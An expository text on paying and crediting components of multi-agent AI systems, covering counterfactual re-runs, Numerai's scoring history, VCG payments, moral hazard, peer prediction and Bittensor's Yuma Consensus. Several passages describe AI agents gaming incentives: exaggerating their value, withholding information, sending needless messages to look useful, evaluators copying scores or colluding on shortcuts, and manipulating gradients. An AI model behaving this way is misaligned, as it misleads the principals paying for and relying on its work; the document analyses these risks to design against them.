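### Credit among language-model agents

The easiest way to assign credit is to have a language model read the record of a run and judge who did what. This has worked poorly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) cites baseline results on the Who&When benchmark in which language-model judges identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time. Stronger models may do better. *Agents that Matter* also finds that when a judge is asked to imagine a team without one of its agents, its estimates do not match the results of actually removing that agent.

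The alternative is to change something and run the team again. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) expresses the effect of an event *e* as *U*(run) − *U*(run with *e* deleted), where *U* is the usefulness of the outcome. It describes such methods as the closest approximation to an event's marginal contribution.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measured how well different estimates match the results of real re-runs. Their teams communicate only through a written record. They rewind the record to the point just before one agent's message, sample several alternative messages from that agent, and let the rest of the team finish the task from each one a few times. The credit for a message is

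credit = average reward after this message − average reward after the alternatives

The first test used two agents, a planner and a solver, working on mathematics problems. With four re-runs per message, the method's ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking from 16 fresh re-runs. This was close to the highest correlation that could be expected, since a second set of 16 re-runs had a correlation of only 0.73 with the reference. A critic, a separate model that predicts the value of each message without re-runs, reached 0.29. Training the critic on four times as much data still left its correlation below 0.69.

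Contributions were much harder to measure in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the re-runs into two halves, ranked the opening agent's messages using each half, and checked whether the two rankings agreed. They still used four alternative messages with four re-runs each.

| Team | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 0.64 |
| 2 agents taking two turns each | 0.46 |
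| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 |
| Chain of 3 agents | 0.16 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 0.15 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 0.01 |

The main reason is that the opening message made less difference to the outcome in the longer chains. In the ten-agent chain, the opening agent merely restates the problem, so there was hardly anything to rank. The result therefore shows that small contributions take many re-runs to measure, not that credit assignment fails for all ten agents. Based on the variances Chen and colleagues report, each half would need roughly 100 re-runs per message, instead of two, to make the ten-agent rankings as reliable as the two-agent ones.

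This kind of credit is good for training, and Chen and colleagues used it to train a better two-agent team than the competing methods did. But it can't be used to set wages, because it scores each message relative to others the same agent might have written. An agent's average credit is therefore zero, however good the agent is.

Chen and colleagues consider deleting an agent's message a biased estimate of credit, because deletion measures the value of the agent's presence. But a principal deciding what to pay wants that value. They deleted the planner's message in 150 runs of a three-agent team. In the 52 cases where the planner had the most influence and its alternative messages differed in value, deletion moved the success rate up or down by an average of 20 percentage points. The increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, and the planner's presence was worth about 2 points. Some of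 the variation was surely sampling noise, and a principal who paid for each task separately would have handed out large bonuses and fines for that noise.

Re-running is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee for systems with hidden state, which an untrusted component may well have, such as a private memory or a model that its owner has replaced since the original run. The owner may also charge for every re-run. *Causal Agent Replay* excludes real tools with side effects, because a payment or an email cannot be undone. *Shapley-Coop* (2025), which uses Shapley values to redistribute rewards among self-interested language-model agents, describes measuring these values directly as challenging.

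### Numerai

The hedge fund Numerai has paid strangers for predictions about stocks for years, and it publishes its formulas. Participants may stake the fund's token, NMR, on their predictions. Numerai's *Staking* explains that the fund combines the staked predictions into a Meta Model and trades on it. The Meta Model is an average weighted by stake, so an unstaked prediction has no influence on it. Staked predictions with a positive score earn more NMR, and Numerai destroys part of the stake on those with a negative score.

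Numerai (2025) announced that its assets had more than doubled in a year, from about $173 million, and Numerai (2026) reported paying out $254,137 worth of NMR in December 2025. According to Numerai's *NumerCon 2026*, the Meta Model continues to outperform any single model the company has built. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own comparison and doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the payment rule.

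Numerai originally paid for accuracy, measured by CORR, the correlation between a participant's predictions and a target that Numerai later calculates from stock returns. But a hundred copies of one good model all score well, and 99 of them add nothing. On 31 May 2020, Numerai began offering payment for Meta Model Contribution (MMC) as an alternative. The payment was twice the MMC score times the stake, with gains and losses capped at 25% of the stake. In its announcement, *MMC*, Numerai expected the scheme to be hard to exploit, with steadier payouts and more of them going to the participants who contributed most.

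MMC measures the part of a prediction that the Meta Model doesn't already contain. Let *p* be a participant's predictions and *m* the Meta Model's, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let *y* be the target. In the current version, described in Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)*, the calculation removes from *p* everything that is proportional to *m* and takes the covariance of the remainder with *y*. This comes to

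MMC = cov(*p*, *y*) − ρ × cov(*m*, *y*)

where ρ is the correlation between *p* and *m*. Suppose the Meta Model's covariance with the target is 0.03. A model that matches this but has a correlation of 0.9 with the Meta Model gets an MMC of 0.003. A less accurate model, with a covariance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.3, gets 0.011. An exact copy of the Meta Model gets zero.

Numerai's founder, Richard Craib, asked how much the Meta Model's correlation with the target would change if a model's stake rose slightly. Numerai derives the same score, up to scale, from that question. MMC therefore resembles leave-one-out, except that it changes a model's weight slightly instead of removing the model, and it has a similar weakness. If one excellent model held all the stake, it would be the Meta Model, and its MMC would be zero.

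#### True Contribution

The fund trades a portfolio that an optimiser builds from the Meta Model's predictions, within risk limits. A model can therefore improve the predictions without improving the portfolio. In 2022 Numerai introduced True Contribution, which was meant to measure a model's effect on the portfolio's return.

Numerai's *True Contribution Details* recounts that the company first tried leave-one-out, rebuilding the portfolio without each participant in turn. Identical predictions got different scores if their stakes differed, and small stakes always scored near zero. The scores also depended on the fund's existing holdings, because the optimiser limited how much it could trade. Numerai replaced this with a derivative,

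TC(*i*) = ∂*R* / ∂*s*(*i*)

where *R* is the return of the optimised portfolio and *s*(*i*) is participant *i*'s stake. The derivative gives identical predictions the same score whatever their stakes, and a single optimisation yields it for everyone. To make the scores more robust, Numerai repeated the calculation 100 times, each time setting a random half of the stakes to zero, and averaged the results. Like the Shapley value, this tests a component in many different teams. For the last problem, it removed the trading limit and used a hypothetical portfolio.

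Repeated calculations with different random halves had a correlation of 99.5%, which shows that the computation was stable. But all the repetitions used the same stock returns, so the correlation is little evidence of whether a high score reflected skill or a lucky month.

Accuracy turned out to be quite different from contribution. When Numerai modelled which of its older metrics predicted True Contribution, CORR explained little once the others were included. A participant in *True Contribution for dummies* gives the example of a Meta Model that predicts every sector well except one. A model that is good at that sector and random elsewhere has low accuracy but improves the Meta Model a great deal.

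Numerai later dropped True Contribution. In *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, the company called it a black box that depended on optimiser settings, which differed between its two funds and changed from time to time. Staking on it was also optional, and many participants with large stakes chose to be paid for accuracy alone. They earned money while their models persistently hurt the portfolio. Stakes returned 30.65% on average in a year when the fund did poorly.

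Numerai therefore planned to pay only for MMC, now scored against a new target that already reflected most of what the optimiser did. One participant objected that people would retrain their models every round to "farm whatever residuum is left", and wanted accuracy to keep earning something. The rule that took effect in January 2024 kept some reward for accuracy. Numerai said it returned to MMC because the metric was more stable, participants could calculate it themselves, and the fund's performance had been most stable when Numerai paid for MMC.

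| From | Basis of pay |
|---|---|
| Before 31 May 2020 | CORR, plus a leaderboard bonus |
| 31 May 2020 | CORR or 2 × MMC, at the participant's choice |
| 9 April 2022 | 0 or 1 × CORR, plus 0, 1 or 2 × True Contribution, at the participant's choice |
| 2 January 2024 | 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC |
| 1 January 2026 | 0.75 × CORR + 2.25 × MMC |
| 28 August 2026 | 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC, over 60 days |
| 6 November 2026 | 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC, over 60 days |

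Numerai's *Scoring* defines the newest scores, which are versions of CORR and MMC that first remove the part of a prediction explained by a set of known exposures. Numerai also scheduled a penalty, starting 14 November 2026, for models whose predictions change a lot from round to round. In Signals, a sister tournament, Numerai (2026) also replaced a measure of contribution to the portfolio with a simpler one for rounds from 25 September.

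Numerai has twice built a measure close to what it cares about and twice replaced it with a simpler one. The reasons for dropping True Contribution make sense for any principal, because owners can hardly improve a number that they cannot calculate or that changes when the principal adjusts its own software. The drawback is that the target has to serve as a proxy for the fund's profits, and Numerai's *New Target for Payouts and Data V5.2* mentions many months of work on just the target introduced in January 2026.

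Component contributions are also unusually easy to measure at Numerai. Every component delivers the same kind of output, a list of numbers about stocks, and the combined model is a weighted average. Once the stock returns are known, the fund can calculate how different weights would have performed without anyone redoing the work. A principal with two solvers and a checker cannot average a draft with a correction. It has to grade the draft separately to find out what the draft would have been worth without the checker, and do another run to find out what a different draft would have led to.

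## Payments that make honest work the best choice

Even if the principal could measure contribution perfectly, it would not know two things that the owners know. For example, A's owner knows that a careful draft costs it 10. Economists call this hidden information. The owner also knows whether A wrote a careful draft or a quick one that looks similar, which is called hidden action. The best-known payment rule for encouraging honesty deals only with hidden information, but hidden action is probably the harder problem for a composite system.

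### What incentive compatibility promises

Incentive compatibility has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, called dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, an owner's honest report must earn it at least as much as any lie, whatever the other owners report. Nisan uses this version in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) use the weaker Bayesian version in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. It requires honesty to give an owner the highest expected profit if the other owners are honest too. The owner calculates that expectation by treating the others' costs as random draws from known distributions.

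The difference matters a lot among strangers, because A's owner can ignore everyone else under a dominant-strategy rule, but under a Bayesian rule it has to know roughly what the others' costs might be and trust them to be honest.

Ordinary pricing meets neither standard. If the principal hires the cheapest solver at its asking price, an owner of A who knows that B will ask for 15 should ask for slightly less than 15 rather than 10.

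The revelation principle says that any result a bargaining game can reach in equilibrium can also be reached by asking owners for honest reports. A coordinator could ask each owner for its cost, work out what that owner would have done in the game's equilibrium, and impose the same result. If an owner could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained by playing the game differently, so the game wouldn't have been in equilibrium. Showing that no honest mechanism can reach some result is therefore enough to show that no game can.

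### The VCG payment

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment meets the strong standard for hidden costs. Every owner reports its cost, and the principal hires the team with the largest surplus, meaning its value minus the reported costs. A and C give 90 − 10 − 5 = 75, and the next-best team, B and C, gives 70. The principal then pays each hired component *i*

payment to *i* = (surplus of the chosen team, leaving out *i*'s cost) − (largest surplus possible without *i*)

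| Component | Surplus leaving out its cost | Largest surplus without it | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 70 (B and C) | 15 | 5 |
| C | 80 | 50 (A alone) | 30 | 25 |

B does no work and gets nothing. The principal pays 45 in total and keeps 45.

A's payment of 15 is what B said its own work would cost. A's report affects only whether the principal hires it:

| A's reported cost | Team hired | Payment to A | A's profit |
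|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A and C | 15 | 5 |
| 10 (the truth) | A and C | 15 | 5 |
| 14 | A and C | 15 | 5 |
| 16 | B and C | 0 | 0 |

Understating its cost doesn't help A either. If a draft really cost A 18, A would earn nothing by reporting 18. By reporting 14, it would win the job but lose 3.

The general proof takes a few lines. Let *T* be the chosen team and *v*(*T*) its value. Subtracting *i*'s true cost from its payment gives

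profit of *i* = [*v*(*T*) − reported costs of the others in *T* − true cost of *i*] − (largest surplus without *i*)

The last term doesn't depend on *i*'s report. The bracket is the surplus of *T*, calculated with *i*'s true cost. If *i* reports that cost, the principal picks the team that makes the bracket as large as possible, which also maximizes *i*'s payoff. A false report can't lead to a team that is better for *i*. This holds whether or not the others report truthfully.

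A component's profit is therefore its leave-one-out contribution to the surplus. A's contribution was zero when all three components were working, but here the principal uses B only if A is missing, so A earns the difference between their costs, which is 5.

Paying components enough to make honesty their best choice can be expensive, especially when they work in sequence. Nisan applies VCG to buying a path through a network where every link has a different owner. The owner of each link on the cheapest path receives the cost of the cheapest path that avoids that link, minus the cost of the other links on the chosen path. Suppose ten agents in a chain can do a job at a cost of 1 each, and the only alternative is a single agent that would do it for 20. Each agent in the chain receives 20 − 9 = 11, so the principal pays 110 for a job that costs the chain 10 and that the single agent could have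 done for 20.

### Who covers the bill

A different payment formula won't fix this unless the principal gives up something else. *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) shows that every mechanism with dominant strategies and efficient outcomes belongs to the family Groves proposed. Holmstrom (1979) extended this result to narrower ranges of possible preferences, as long as the range is smoothly connected. Within the family, the principal can change only the part of *i*'s payment that does not depend on *i*'s report. For instance, the principal could charge C's owner a flat entry fee of 10. But if C's work cost 25, its owner would lose 5 by taking part and would stay away, even though C adds 30.

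The total payment can even exceed the value of the work. If B leaves the market, the largest surplus possible without A is zero, so A's payment rises to 85. C still gets 30, so the principal pays 115 for an answer worth 90. *Two-sided matching, private information, and the impossibility of ex post efficient trade* proves that deficits are unavoidable in a class of markets where traders complement one another, if participation is voluntary and honesty is a dominant strategy.

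The principal could offer A a fixed price of 40 instead. A's owner would still have no reason to lie, and the principal would keep 20 after paying C. But if A's cost were 50, its owner would refuse, and the principal would lose a team with a surplus of 35.

A mechanism balances its budget if the participants' payments add up to zero, with no outside subsidy or surplus. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, credit Hurwicz, Walker and their own earlier work with proving that a mechanism cannot generally balance its budget while remaining efficient and honest in the strong sense. According to Myerson and Satterthwaite, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found mechanisms that achieve all three under the Bayesian version of honesty, but some participants may expect to lose by taking part.

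Myerson and Satterthwaite added the requirement that taking part be worthwhile for everyone. They proved that no mechanism can meet all the requirements, even with one buyer and one seller, if the ranges of their possible valuations overlap. In their example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Efficient trade then needs an average outside subsidy of 1/6, equal to the entire average gain from trade. Without a subsidy, the best mechanism allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. This blocks about 44% of the worthwhile trades but loses only about 16% of the gain, because the blocked trades are the least valuable.

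These results are less worrying than they sound for a principal with many suppliers, because it has its own money to spend and competition keeps payments down. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that even two parties can sometimes trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse, and it cites many earlier papers in which trade becomes almost efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows. But VCG makes scarce components expensive, and those components are the main reason to deal with strangers.

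### Work that nobody can see

VCG assumes that A delivers the draft that the principal paid for. Suppose A can write a quick draft at a cost of 2 that looks like the careful one. The principal pays 15 either way, so A's owner earns 13 from the quick draft and only 5 from the careful one.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied whether a team could solve this problem by sharing what it produces. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) sets out the model and a full proof. Each member chooses an effort level and bears its cost. Everyone can see the team's total output *x* but nobody else's effort. Member *i* receives a share *s*ᵢ(*x*), and the shares must add up to *x*. Under Border's assumptions, no sharing rule that meets this condition makes the efficient effort levels an equilibrium.

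Suppose one member slacks off slightly and output falls by 1. Near the efficient effort level, the slacker also saves effort worth about 1, since otherwise a different level would be more efficient. To deter slacking, the payment rule must therefore cut the slacker's pay by about 1. Nobody can tell who slacked, so the rule must cut every member's pay by that amount. With *n* members, total pay must fall by about *n*, even though output fell by only 1.

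A team can escape this result by giving money away. In Border's example, each member receives a bonus larger than its effort cost if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. The bonuses add up to less than the output. The principal might promise A 30 and C 10 if the answer is worth 90. If each expects the other to work, both do best by working.

Somebody has to keep the remaining money, and Holmstrom assigned this role to the principal. He argued that this arrangement gives firms that partly separate ownership from labour an advantage over partnerships, which divide everything among the people who do the work. A composite system without an owner would need someone else to keep the remaining money.

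Whoever keeps the money may also profit from failure. In the example, the principal keeps 50 if both components work. If C does nothing, the principal gets A's draft, worth 60, and owes no bonuses. It could then pay C's owner 6 to leave C idle and keep 54 instead of 50, while C's owner would earn 6 instead of 5.

Chance makes bonuses expensive, because even careful work sometimes fails. An owner will take care only if

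bonus × (increase in the chance of success) ≥ extra cost of careful work

Suppose a careful draft leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and a quick one 60% of the time. Careful work costs A 8 more than quick work, so the bonus for a correct answer must be at least 8 / 0.3, or about 27. At that bonus, A earns 24 on average for work that costs 10. If care raised the chance of success by only one percentage point, the bonus would have to be 800, far more than the answer is worth. Since most contributions in a large composite are probably small, a bonus based on the final result is a poor way to motivate each component.

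Fines can reduce the average payment, because the incentive to work honestly depends only on the difference between pay for success and pay for failure. In the 90% case, the principal could pay about 13 for success and take 14 from the owner's stake for failure, making the average payment roughly equal to A's cost. In the one-point case, an owner would still have to put hundreds of units at risk.

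*How to share it out* (2017) shows that a team can divide its entire output and still work efficiently if it can also base pay on a ranking of its members' efforts, even an imprecise one. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a team of *n* members with several measures of output can generally balance its budget and work efficiently only if the number of measures is greater than (sum of all *a*ᵢ) / (*n* − 1), where *a*ᵢ is the number of separate choices member *i* makes. Two measures are enough for ten members who make one choice each. If each of the ten makes 20 choices, the team needs 23 measures, and a language-model agent surely makes more than 20 choices in a long task.

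### Exact answers and correct values

The VCG proof also requires the principal to find the best team exactly. Nisan and Ronen (2007) point out in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that this is infeasible for complex problems, and that using a good approximation instead can destroy the guarantee that honesty is the best choice. They prove that this happens with essentially all reasonable approximations for combinatorial auctions, where bidders want combinations of items, and for many cost-minimisation problems.

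A small example from Nisan's lecture slides shows how. Two buyers want some of three identical units:

| Units received | Value to buyer 1 | Value to buyer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best allocation gives one unit to buyer 1 and two to buyer 2, for a total value of 4.8. An approximate algorithm gives two to buyer 1 and one to buyer 2, for a total value of 4. If buyer 1 falsely claims that one unit is worth 5 to it, the algorithm chooses the best allocation, and under VCG payments buyer 1's profit rises by the full 0.8. This lie happens to help everyone, but participants do best by guessing the algorithm's mistakes.

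Eslami's procedure for choosing agents one at a time is also an approximation, so adding VCG payments would not automatically make agents honest. According to Nisan, VCG payments keep agents honest under an approximation exactly when the algorithm finds the best allocation among all those it could produce. A principal could meet this condition by listing a few permitted teams before seeing any reports, then choosing the best team on the list. This might miss a better team, but honesty would remain each owner's best choice.

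Wrong value estimates cause a different problem. If the principal believes that C adds 30 when it adds nothing, the principal wastes money, but C's owner still has no reason to lie about its cost. A component that can influence the estimate, however, has a reason to exaggerate its value. If A overstates the value of its drafts by 20 and the principal believes it, A's payment goes up by 20. Eslami lists exaggerated confidence among the ways self-interested agents may misbehave, along with avoiding difficult tasks, withholding information and sending unnecessary messages to look useful.

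Eslami leaves open whether payments based on noisy estimates of Shapley values could preserve any version of the VCG guarantee. The simplest scheme, which divides the surplus by Shapley value, fails even when the values are exact. Suppose the principal hires A and C, covers their costs, and divides the surplus of 75 among all three components this way. B receives about 26.7 for doing nothing, because it could have replaced A. If B's owner claims a cost of 11 instead of 15, B still isn't hired, but it looks like a better substitute and receives about 28.7.

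Noise by itself may be less of a problem for honest reporting of costs. If the principal fixes its estimates before any component reports, and no component can influence them, the VCG proof still holds for the estimated values. Noise is likely to hurt when actions are hidden, because a component that can hardly affect its measured contribution has little reason to work carefully.

### Honest gradients

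A scheme for joint training shows what a designer can achieve with weaker guarantees. In distributed gradient descent, several owners train one model without pooling their data. At each step, an owner calculates a gradient, the change to the model's parameters that would most reduce the error on its own data. It updates its copy of the model with the gradient, then exchanges parameters with its neighbours and averages them.

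An owner can cheat by exaggerating its gradients, which pulls the shared model towards its own data, or by adding noise, which makes a competitor's model worse. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, calculate the first effect for a group estimating an average. If one of *N* owners multiplies its gradients by *a*, the distance between the final estimate and the average of its own data is multiplied by *N* / (*a* + *N* − 1). With five owners, exaggerating gradients by a factor of 6 halves the distance.

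Their remedy is a payment between each pair of neighbours at each step. Let θᵢ(*t*) be owner *i*'s parameters at step *t*. The payment depends on how abruptly they change course:

Δᵢ = ‖θᵢ(*t*+1) − 2θᵢ(*t*) + θᵢ(*t*−1)‖²

payment from *i* to *j* = *k* × (Δᵢ − Δⱼ)

where *k* is a coefficient that varies over time, and a negative amount means that *j* pays *i*. Both neighbours already have the parameters they need, so they can check the sum without a central server. Whatever one pays, the other receives, so the budget always balances.

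The guarantee is approximate. If all the other owners are honest, an owner's total expected gain from manipulation stays below a fixed amount ε, however long training runs. The copies also converge to the best shared model. The designer can make ε smaller by raising *k*, but owners then pay each other more, and Chen and Wang acknowledge that this may make participation uneconomic for some. The scheme is consistent with the impossibility results, since it balances its budget but gives up exact honesty, assumes that the others are honest, and doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits from taking part.

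The theorems also assume that losses are convex, meaning the error function has no separate valleys where training could get stuck, and that owners can only amplify their gradients or add noise that averages zero. Chen and Wang argue that an owner gains nothing by sending zero gradients, because its model would be worse. This is reasonable for owners who want the model, but an owner who takes part only for the money may not care. Chen and Wang concede that agents indifferent to their own results might collect payments by consistently using very small gradients.

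In the experiments, five agents in a ring trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten characters and to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Three agents were honest and two manipulated their gradients. Without payments, the manipulators did better the more they exaggerated or the more noise they added. With a large enough *k*, honesty was their best choice. When the manipulators chose whatever settings paid them most, the payments reduced the damage to the model's accuracy. The theorem assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have, and covers only one manipulator at a time, so the scheme worked somewhat outside the conditions it was proved for. However, the test was small, and the accuracy results come from three runs.

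### Incentives as a tool for alignment

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, want to use incentive compatibility for alignment more generally. They argue that developers train a model towards a fixed objective, but people in different situations need different things from it. They suggest changing the rules around the model, rather than its objective, so that pursuing the objective produces what people want in each situation.

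Zhang and colleagues give the example of two agents dividing a cake. Each wants as much as possible, but the user wants an equal division. The agent that cuts the cake will take everything if it also chooses first, but if it must choose last, it does best by cutting equal halves. This rule produces an equal division without retraining the agents or teaching them fairness. Zhang and colleagues suggest searching automatically for such rules to suit each situation.

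This is attractive for untrusted components because the principal can set the rules without inspecting anyone's model. But the principal still has to know what the agents want. The cake rule works because everyone knows both agents want cake. Zhang and colleagues assume that AI agents are self-interested and will maximise the objectives training gave them, but offer no experiments to support this.

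They also cite the revelation principle to call incentive compatibility a "free lunch", which is too generous. Under that principle, a mechanism that makes honesty the best choice can achieve any result that some game can achieve. Myerson and Satterthwaite used it to prove that some desirable results are impossible under any game, including those mechanisms.

It is also unclear whether trained models respond to payments as the theory assumes. A frozen model won't react to a new price, so the theory fits the models' owners better than the models themselves. The evidence on models that bid for themselves is mixed. Gemp and colleagues' policies learned to shade their bids, but Struski and colleagues' language models traded poorly.

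Even if the agents respond as assumed, the rule changes only their behaviour. The agent that cuts the cake into equal halves still wants all of it, and will take it all if it finds a way to choose first.

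## Paying evaluators when there is no answer key

A bonus for correct answers works only if someone finds out which answers were correct. Numerai can wait for the stock returns, and a mathematics benchmark comes with solutions. But there is no answer key for the quality of a summary or an illustration, so the principal has to rely on the opinions of checkers such as C, who have costs and interests of their own.

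Checking is also a hidden action. Reading a draft properly costs C's owner 5, while reporting "pass" without reading costs nothing, so an owner on a flat fee does best by never reading. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation behind the early Bittensor network, reports that some evaluators there skipped the evaluation, copied other people's scores and earned at least as much as honest evaluators.

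One remedy is to mix in test drafts whose faults the principal already knows. If one draft in 50 is a test, a checker that never reads saves 5 per draft, or 250 for each test it fails, so the penalty for failing must exceed 250. Opentensor suggests such tests but leaves them for future work. The tests don't work if checkers can recognise them.

Sometimes an evaluator can prove that it did the work. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for verifying that strangers' computers ran a language model, addresses the problem of a lazy verifier that approves everything. It requires each verifier to commit to a fingerprint of its own computation before learning which randomly chosen parts it must show. A verifier that skipped the computation almost certainly cannot produce those parts, and it loses part of its stake. This works because rerunning a model has a correct result. The check proves that a computation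 took place, but it cannot prove that an essay is good.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays an evaluator for what its report reveals about another evaluator's report. Opentensor credits the method to a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. Suppose a second checker, D, reads the same drafts as C. If both read carefully, they reach these verdicts on every 100 drafts:

| | D passes | D fails |
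|---|---|---|
| C passes | 68 | 12 |
| C fails | 12 | 8 |

Simply paying C for agreeing with D would encourage lying. When C finds a fault, D still passes the draft 12 times out of 20. C would therefore match D 60% of the time by reporting "pass" and only 40% of the time by reporting the fault.

Peer prediction treats C's report as a forecast instead. A report of "pass" becomes a forecast that D will pass the draft with probability 0.85 (68 out of 80), and "fail" becomes a forecast of 0.6. The principal pays for the accuracy of the forecast, using a formula under which the true probability earns the most on average. Economists call this a proper scoring rule. If *p* is the forecast, one such rule is

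payment = 1 − (1 − *p*)² if D passes the draft, and 1 − *p*² if D fails it

| What C found | Average pay for reporting "pass" | Average pay for reporting "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| A fault | 0.70 | 0.76 |

C now does best by reporting what it found, as long as D does the same, and nobody needs to know whether the draft was actually good.

But the incentive to read is weak. A careful C earns 0.85 on average, and a C that passes every draft without reading it earns 0.8375. To make this difference cover the reading cost of 5, the principal would have to multiply all payments by 400. It could then subtract a fixed 335 per draft to bring the average payment back down to 5, but C would owe 224 whenever it passed a draft that D failed.

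The more serious problem is that the checkers can agree without reading anything. If both always report "pass", each earns 0.98, more than the 0.85 that honest checkers earn. Neither gains by being the only one to read, so this is also an equilibrium.

Opentensor describes a later version, from a 2016 paper by Shnayder and colleagues, that removes the reward for constant reports. It rewards two checkers for agreeing on a draft they both scored, then subtracts the agreement between their reports on two different drafts. With one point for each match, honest checkers agree on 76% of shared drafts and 68% of pairs of different drafts, so they earn 0.08 points on average. Checkers that always report "pass" agree every time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

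But this version still rewards checkers who agree for the wrong reason. Suppose both checkers pass the longest 80% of drafts and fail the rest. They agree on every shared draft and on 68% of mismatched pairs, so they earn 0.32, four times as much as careful readers. Two checkers that run on the same language model might develop a shortcut like this without communicating. Peer prediction therefore works only if careful reading is the easiest way for checkers to agree, and a principal who cannot check the work has little evidence that it is.

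### Bittensor's markets for evaluation

*Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) describes Bittensor as a network of 128 subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. A subnet has up to 256 participants. Miners do the work, and validators score it. The subnet's miners receive 41% of its newly minted tokens, its validators another 41%, and its owner 18%. According to Maymin, who co-owns a project on the network, Bittensor was issuing about $1.2 million worth of tokens a day at March 2026 prices.

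Other token holders can delegate their tokens to a validator in return for a share of its income. The delegated tokens add to the validator's stake, which increases its voting weight. Before February 2025, the largest validators decided how to divide new tokens among the subnets. Since then, each subnet has had its own token, and investor demand for that token has determined the subnet's share.

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, which specifies the network's scoring rule, explains why the network doesn't simply verify the work. A storage network can demand cryptographic proof that a computer still holds a file, but no such proof exists for generated text. Bittensor's validators also test miners on different tasks, so even honest validators will disagree, and a group of validators can hide biased scores among these differences.

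### Yuma Consensus step by step

Yuma Consensus turns the validators' scores into pay for both miners and validators.

1. **Weights.** Each validator divides a total weight of 1 among the miners according to how useful it finds them. (These weights have nothing to do with the weights inside a neural network.)
2. **Stake-weighted median.** For each miner, the rule finds the highest weight that validators with at least half the stake support, meaning that they gave the miner that weight or more. This is the miner's consensus weight.
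3. **Clipping.** The rule cuts any weight above the consensus down to the consensus. It leaves lower weights as they are.
4. **Miner incentive.** The rule multiplies each clipped weight by the validator's stake and adds up the results for each miner. A miner's share of the grand total is its share of miner pay.
5. **Validator bonds.** A bond is a validator's claim on part of the validator pay attached to one miner. The validator's new bond is its share of that miner's stake-weighted total. The rule typically combines 10% of the new bond with 90% of the old one, so bonds change gradually. A validator's pay is the sum of its bonds, each multiplied by the miner's share of miner pay.

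The bonds are supposed to reward validators that back good miners early, but with the default settings, weight above the consensus earns no bond.

Suppose honest validators hold 60% of the stake and a cabal of validators that favour their own miner holds 40%. The one honest miner deserves 90% of the pay, and the cabal's miner deserves 10%.

| | Honest miner | Cabal's miner |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from honest validators | 0.9 | 0.1 |
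| Weight from the cabal | 0 | 1 |
| Consensus weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cabal's weight after clipping | 0 | 0.1 |
| Stake-weighted total | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Share of miner pay | 84% | 16% |

Without clipping, the cabal's miner would have received 46%. With clipping, it still gets more than the 10% it deserves, because the rule cuts weights that are too high but doesn't raise ones that are too low, so the cabal's zero still lowers the honest miner's share.

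The bonds reduce the pay of the cabal's validators more sharply. These validators hold 40% of the bonds in their own miner, which earned 16% of miner pay, and none in the honest miner. Once the bonds have settled, they therefore receive about 6% of validator pay despite holding 40% of the stake. If everyone adds their earnings to their stake, the cabal's share of the votes shrinks.

If the cabal holds 60% of the stake instead, the same arithmetic favours it. Its validators give the honest miner nothing, so that miner's consensus weight is 0, and the rule clips the honest validators' 0.9 down to 0. The cabal's miner takes all the miner pay. Honest validators get about 6% of validator pay, and only because they gave the cabal's miner a weight of 0.1. The rule protects whichever side has more stake, whether or not it is honest.

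### How much honest work the rule needs

Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants, 64 of them validators, to find out when an honest majority keeps its majority. The cabal chose the weights that hurt the honest side most. The table shows how much honest utility, the share of useful work that honest miners do, the honest side needed to keep a 60% share of the stake.

| Setting | Values tried | Honest utility needed |
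|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores, relative to the average weight | 0%, 20%, 40% | 60%, 67%, 73% |
| Penalty on bonds above the consensus | none, half, full | 78%, 76%, 73% |
| Validators' share of pay | 0%, 25%, 50% | 82%, 78%, 73% |

The honest side needs to do more of the useful work as scores get noisier, because biased weights are then harder to distinguish from honest disagreement. Bittensor typically observes a spread in scores of 20% to 40% on the live network. It warns that, at the noisy end of this range, a bad actor with 40% of the stake that does 30% of the useful work can gain a majority over time. In *Stake-Based Consensus for Utility Scoring*, Luus, Steeves and colleagues found a similar weakness in a variant that uses a stake-weighted average instead of the median, where 40% of the stake and 25% of the utility were enough.

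Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve this. If validators with 60% of the stake have to support a weight, honest validators with less than 60% get no protection, even if honest miners do all the useful work.

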